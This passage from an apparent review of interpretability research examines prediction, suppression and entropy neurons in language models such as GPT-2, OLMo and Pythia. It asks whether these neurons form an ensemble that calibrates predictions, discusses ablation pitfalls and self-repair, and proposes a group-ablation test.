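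Neuron 10,972 in layer 30, which acts on the word "when", illustrates the problem. If the stream contains no sign of "when" but does contain words related to time, the neuron activates negatively and raises "when". If the words related to time are missing as well, it activates positively and lowers "when". The rule classes it as a prediction neuron, which matches its strongest activations but leaves out the cases where it lowers "when".

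The counts also depend on the cut-offs. For OLMo, Gerstner and Schütze classed the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, then set the excess kurtosis cut-off at about 231, high enough that no neuron belonged to both groups. A neuron that moves a set of tokens equally and leaves the rest unchanged meets this cut-off only if the set is at most 0.4% of the vocabulary. For the GPT-2 cut-off of 10, the limit is 8.4%. The idealised year neuron, with a kurtosis of 142, would not count as a prediction neuron under the OLMo cut-off.

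With this strict cut-off, 1,319 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons are prediction neurons and 410 are suppression neurons, about 0.5% in total. Both types lie mostly in the final layers, as do partition neurons, though less consistently. This supports Gurnee and colleagues' finding that these neurons appear late in the network. The totals aren't evidence for or against a shift from prediction to suppression, because they combine all layers and the sign rule is unreliable. Suppression neurons could still dominate the last layers despite being fewer overall.

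### Removing a direction is different from suppressing tokens

Gerstner and Schütze mainly studied how a neuron's output relates to its input. An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron weakens one. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, but its other input determines the sign and size of the change. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to either input.

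Across 12 gated models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. Late neurons therefore tend towards depletion, although few are clear depletion neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion might perform residual sharpening, and they plan to test this with ablations.

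Their figures for OLMo-7B suggest that this is not further evidence of late suppression. The table below combines their conditional and atypical subtypes with the main ones.

| Relation of output to input | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 274 | 1 | 149 | 13,330 |
| Enrichment | 83 | 0 | 180 | 122,607 |
| Proportional change | 136 | 206 | 155 | 23,942 |
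| Orthogonal output | 826 | 203 | 516 | 192,377 |

Of the 275 depletion neurons that act on a small set of tokens, all but one count as prediction neurons. This is possible because a neuron can detect the opposite of a token's direction. Neuron 10,900 in layer 29 detects that "these" is missing from the stream and that words such as "today" or "nowadays" are present. It then promotes "these", as in "these days", by removing a direction that counts against it.

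The sign rule could have misclassified some of these neurons. The rule should work best for the 73 typical depletion neurons, whose input vectors are strongly aligned or opposed, and it labels all 73 as prediction neurons. So the trend towards depletion shows that late neurons tend to reverse part of what they read, but it isn't evidence that they lower the scores of related tokens.

The two properties are also separate in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights lie mostly in the first quarter of the network, while the suppression neurons are at the end. Gerstner and Schütze take this difference between GPT-2 and their 12 models as a sign that gated models have a quite different internal structure.

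### Looped models

Some recent models, called looped models, run the same layers several times before they predict a token. Their prediction and suppression neurons could sit at the end of the whole computation or at the end of each pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, computed the share of both types in each layer of several looped models and found that the patterns tended to be similar to those in ordinary models.

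Most of the looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied end with a few separate layers, called the coda, that run only once. The prediction and suppression neurons in these models tend to lie in the coda. Ouro, a 24-layer model trained with four loops, has no coda, so its prediction and suppression neurons lie in the repeated layers and run in every loop.

In Ouro, the stream is close to a prediction by the end of a loop, so the early layers of the next loop have to turn it back into a form suitable for further processing. Blayney and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied the logit lens to multiple-choice science questions. Within the later loops, accuracy fell and then rose again.

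In Ouro, a neuron in the last layer acts several times before the model gives its final answer. Training also scores the prediction after every loop, so each loop has to end in a usable output. This suggests prediction and suppression neurons are concentrated wherever the model has to produce a readable prediction, however much computation follows. But the evidence is more about where these neurons are than about the order of the two types. The looped version of Llama, for example, has gated neurons, so the division into the two types is uncertain there too.

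### What neuron counts leave out

All these layer-by-layer comparisons count neurons equally, regardless of how often or how strongly they activate. Suppose a layer has 100 prediction neurons and 300 suppression neurons with equally long output weights. If each prediction neuron fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 3, and each suppression neuron fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 1, the total activation per token averages 30 for the prediction neurons and 3 for the suppression neurons. The layer would mostly promote tokens even though three quarters of these neurons suppress them.

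Such differences are plausible. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons fire less often than most neurons in the same layer but usually have larger weights. Almost all late universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons, so many neurons of these types probably have strong but infrequent effects. However, they did not compare the typical activations of prediction and suppression neurons layer by layer.

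Lad and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect by recording the size of each feed-forward layer's output on real text. In all 16 models it rises towards the end, so the late layers write strongly to the residual stream. But each layer's output is a sum over all its neurons, and a few highly active ones could outweigh hundreds of others. Comparing prediction and suppression neurons would require multiplying each neuron's projection by its activation on ordinary text and adding up the results separately for each type.

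## Do these neurons form an ensemble that calibrates the prediction?

Gurnee and colleagues propose that prediction and suppression neurons form an ensemble that estimates how likely the next token is to belong to a given set, such as years. Their evidence is that suppression neurons activate much more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, and that many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set. They infer that each neuron makes a partly independent error, and that the combined estimate is therefore more robust and better calibrated. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time.

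The observations come from plots of example neurons in model a. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure the correlation between the neurons' errors or the neurons' effect on calibration, so the inference that they form a calibrating ensemble goes beyond the observations.

### Why a neuron might suppress the right answer

Some neurons lower the scores of years just before a year appears, which seems odd. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain.

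Suppose 1% of all tokens are years, and a suppression neuron activates at 2% of positions. If the next token is a year at 30% of those positions, the neuron activates before 60% of years but only 1.4% of other tokens. It is then about 42 times as likely to activate before a year as before another token, even though the next token is not a year 70% of the time it activates.

Whether the suppression helps depends on what the model would have predicted without it. Suppose the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 50% at these positions. Lowering their logits by 0.85 reduces this to the correct 30%. If we count only whether the next token is a year, the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) rises by 0.51 when a year follows and falls by 0.34 when none does. A year follows only 30% of the time, so the suppression reduces the average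 loss by about 0.08, even though it lowers the probability of the right answer in those cases.

But if the rest of the model already gave years 30%, the same suppression would cut this to about 15% and make the prediction worse. The neuron would activate at the same positions in both cases, so its activation pattern is compatible with calibration but isn't evidence that the neuron improves it.

### How much an ensemble could gain

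Suppose $n$ neurons each estimate the evidence for a year. Each estimate has an error with variance $s^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is then

$$r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}.$$

More neurons shrink only the second term. The table gives the variance as a multiple of $s^2$.

| Correlation between errors | 8 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
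| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If the neurons' errors are independent, averaging eight of them cuts the variance to an eighth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, eight neurons do no better than two independent ones, and adding another 56 hardly helps. The benefit depends mostly on this correlation, which nobody seems to have measured. It is probably well above zero, because neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream. If an earlier layer wrongly encodes a page number as a date, every year neuron that relies on this information will make the same error.

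The formula applies to neurons that push in the same direction. If a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron both overestimate the chance of a year, their errors partly cancel, so highly correlated errors would help, but anything useful that both neurons detect would cancel too. Such a pair is useful only if the two neurons respond differently to the evidence, for example if the suppression neuron activates only when the evidence is fairly strong.

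Lower variance also doesn't guarantee calibration, because if all eight neurons overestimate the chance of a year by the same amount, their average does too.

Lad and colleagues ran a small experiment on GPT-2 XL that comes closest to testing whether these neurons work better together. They collected equal numbers of passages in which the next token was or wasn't the suffix "ing". Using the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons, they trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs, to tell the two kinds of passage apart. Every probe that used several neurons beat the probes that used only one. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model. Some probes that used groups of prediction neurons did better than the model.

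This supports the idea that suppression neurons carry information about whether their tokens are coming, and that different neurons carry partly different information. It is weaker evidence for an ensemble. The probe's weights were fitted separately, so its success doesn't show that GPT-2 combines the neurons in the same way. The neurons might also respond to different contexts for "ing", in which case combining them would help by covering more contexts rather than by averaging out errors. The comparison with the model favours the probe, which only had to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds, while the model had to rank "ing" above 50,256 other tokens. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than calibration.

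### Other explanations for near-duplicate neurons

A model could use one neuron with larger output weights instead of several similar ones, so the number of apparent duplicates among universal neurons surprised Gurnee and colleagues. For example, they found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a sequence. They list four possible explanations for the duplicates besides an ensemble.

Training with weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights, could favour spreading a computation over several neurons. If a neuron's input weights have length $u$ and its output weights have length $v$, doubling the output weights gives a penalty of $u^2 + 4v^2$. Two copies of the original neuron have the same effect on the output and a penalty of $2u^2 + 2v^2$, which is lower whenever $2v^2 > u^2$. Weight decay could therefore favour duplicates even if they made identical errors, which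 averaging would not reduce.

Dropout is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-2 was trained with dropout on the output of each feed-forward layer, not on individual neurons. When dropout removes an entry of that output, it removes both copies' contributions to that entry.

Some duplicates could also be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. Others might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, so they would look like duplicates in most texts but not in all.

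Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of neurons throughout the network and found very few literal duplicates. They count this as evidence for both the ensemble explanation and the one based on rare features. Both explanations predict neurons with similar but not identical weights, so the result doesn't help us choose between them. It is also weak evidence about late suppression neurons in particular, because the comparison wasn't limited to them.

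Neurons that share a set of tokens could also respond to different contexts. For example, one year neuron might respond to citations and another to biographies. They would then seldom activate together, so there would be few errors to average. Measuring how often neurons with the same token set activate at the same position would help distinguish this from an ensemble.

### Sharpening is not the same as calibrating

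Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons make the distribution sharper or better calibrated at the end of the network. These are different effects, and suppression doesn't guarantee either. If a set of tokens has a total probability of 90%, lowering their logits by 1 reduces it to 77%, which makes the choice between the set and all other tokens less certain. If the total starts at 10%, the same change reduces it to 4%, which makes the choice more certain.

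Either change could improve or harm calibration. If a token from the set follows 77% of the time, the reduction from 90% corrects an overconfident prediction. If one follows 95% of the time, the model was already underconfident and the neuron makes this worse. To tell which is happening, we have to compare the predictions with what actually comes next. Lad and colleagues found that entropy rises in the final layers of some Pythia models, which they take as a sign that the model is toning down overconfident predictions. But this rise alone doesn't show that the earlier predictions were too confident.

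*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) cites work from 2025 that used the logit lens on multiple-choice tests and found a late phase that corrects calibration. Suppression neurons are also in the late layers, but so are attention heads and many other neurons that could contribute to this correction.

Good calibration also does not require a special group of neurons. Language models learn to minimise the average loss described above, which is lowest when they give the true probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory in which calibration emerges from this standard training whenever the model can easily estimate how its own answers will be distributed. The whole network could produce this result, so good calibration in GPT-2 would support the ensemble hypothesis only if removing the neurons made it worse.

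### Neurons that control confidence

The best causal evidence about confidence concerns entropy neurons, which barely change the ranking of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium at various activations and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of neuron 945 greatly increased the final layer norm's divisor and flattened the output distribution, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. A neuron in the previous layer with nearly opposite output weights (cosine −0.886) had the opposite effect on both the divisor and the entropy.

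Opposed pairs like this could let a model adjust its confidence in both directions. However, forcing a neuron to a fixed value only shows what it can do, and it may behave differently on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also found that higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered entropy in some cases.

Stolfo and colleagues studied such neurons at their natural activations. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, once normally and once with the layer norm's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change in loss. These neurons write mostly to a few directions in the residual stream that $W_U$ maps almost to zero, so they can increase the stream's norm without changing individual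 logits much.

One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but the next token was "other", and the neuron reduced the loss. The neuron has an even stronger effect on repeated text, where models tend to be very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens and held the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions for the second copy fell by up to 70%.

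We would expect this pattern from anything that flattens a distribution. Suppose a neuron lowers the top token from 90% to 80% and doubles the probability of every other token. The loss rises by 0.12 when the top token is right and falls by 0.69 when it is wrong, so the neuron lowers the average loss only if the top token is wrong more than about 15% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show whether the neurons help on average, because it averages the absolute change in loss, which counts increases and decreases the same way. They acknowledge that they rely on proxies for confidence.

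They also discovered token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Like partition neurons, these affect most of the vocabulary. Neuron 417 in the last layer of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so this moves its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. The neuron seems to correct a specific bias, which is close to the role of suppression neurons in the ensemble hypothesis. But it works on the whole vocabulary rather than on a small related set, so the finding doesn't directly apply to suppression neurons.

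### Late layers that lower the likeliest token

More direct evidence about suppression comes from research on self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on another prompt.

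In the intact model, late feed-forward layers often lowered the logit of the most likely token. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted this token, the later feed-forward layers lowered its logit less, and another attention layer sometimes promoted it more. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout can't have caused these responses, because the model was trained without it.

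Late suppression in this model therefore depends on how strongly earlier layers promote a token. This is consistent with neurons that activate when a year is likely, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may help explain the result. But if the late layers always removed the same fraction of what earlier layers added, the model could get the same prediction by adding less. Suppression would improve calibration only if it were stronger in texts where the earlier layers tend to be overconfident. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the late layers recalibrate predictions over a wider range of tokens.

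Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to ordinary text and to single attention heads. Self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Only a few neurons did most of the erasing on each prompt, and these neurons differed between prompts. This looks more like a division of labour than a fixed group that always acts together, although they did not sort the neurons by token set.

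*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the output of the one before it. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and is absent in GPT-2, so this broader kind of correction doesn't seem to explain GPT-2's suppression neurons.

### Why removing one neuron can mislead

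One test is to remove a suppression neuron and see whether calibration gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such tests can mislead if other neurons duplicate or cancel the removed neuron's effect.

Suppose eight neurons each lower the logits of years by 0.25, and the probability of a year is 30% with all eight active. Removing one raises it to only 35%, so that neuron could look unimportant, but removing all eight raises it to 76%. Conversely, suppose a prediction neuron always raises the logits of years by 1 and a suppression neuron always lowers them by 1. Removing either one has a large effect, even though the two cancel out when both are present.

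Self-repair also makes it harder to measure a neuron's direct effect by removing it. If an early neuron adds 2 to a token's logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 1.2, removing the early neuron also removes their response, so the logit falls by only 0.8 rather than 2.

The layer norm can also compensate for a removed component. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the layer norm divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for around 30% of self-repair. It is especially important for calibration because changing the divisor sharpens or flattens the whole distribution, regardless of which tokens the removed neuron acted on.

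### Group ablations and the missing test

Removing a whole group avoids some of these problems. For most layers, GPT-2 still works when that layer alone is removed, which suggests that its components overlap, but a layer is far too large a group to test this hypothesis. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, came closer to a test by setting all universal neurons in GPT-2 small to zero together. These made up about 5% of the neurons, and removing them substantially increased the loss and changed the predictions.

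Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons changed little. Those are about 95% of the total, so the result would be surprising if true and needs replication. Universal neurons also include many types, and removing them did the most damage in the first layer, far from the late suppression neurons. They didn't separate prediction from suppression neurons or measure calibration, and they leave ablating separate neuron families to future work.

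A study of attention heads shows more clearly what a causal test of suppression could look like. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used unfinished sentences in which one name appears twice and another once. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the sentence should end with "Mary". In each of three Pythia models, they found the head that contributed most to the preference for the correct name and replaced its output with an average. The head's direct effect was to lower the repeated name's score.

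| Pythia model | Fall in the correct name's lead (logits) | Accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2.66 | 78% |
| 410 million parameters | 1.76 | 90% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.59 | 99% |

The models still usually preferred the correct name, so other components must also support it. Accuracy alone would have made the head in the largest model look almost irrelevant. Dahiya and Blondin also copied each head's final weights into an early version of the same model that still preferred the repeated name. This closed 35–68% of the gap to the final model, which shows that suppression can improve a prediction considerably. However, the experiment didn't measure calibration. Unlike these heads, which suppress a wrong answer, a year neuron often suppresses a right one.

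No published study appears to have ablated a whole group of suppression neurons and measured calibration. A test could use one set of texts to find all the neurons that suppress year tokens, then hold those neurons at their average activations on another set. It would group positions by the probability the model gives to a year coming next, and compare that probability with how often a year follows in each group, before and after the ablation. The ensemble hypothesis predicts that the match will worsen more than it does after ablating a similar number of random neurons with equally strong outputs.

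Removing the neurons one at a time, in many orders, would show whether each additional neuron helps and how quickly the benefit levels off. Neurons in the last layer would be the easiest to test, because no later neurons or attention heads could compensate for their loss. The layer norm's divisor could still change, but researchers can hold it fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.
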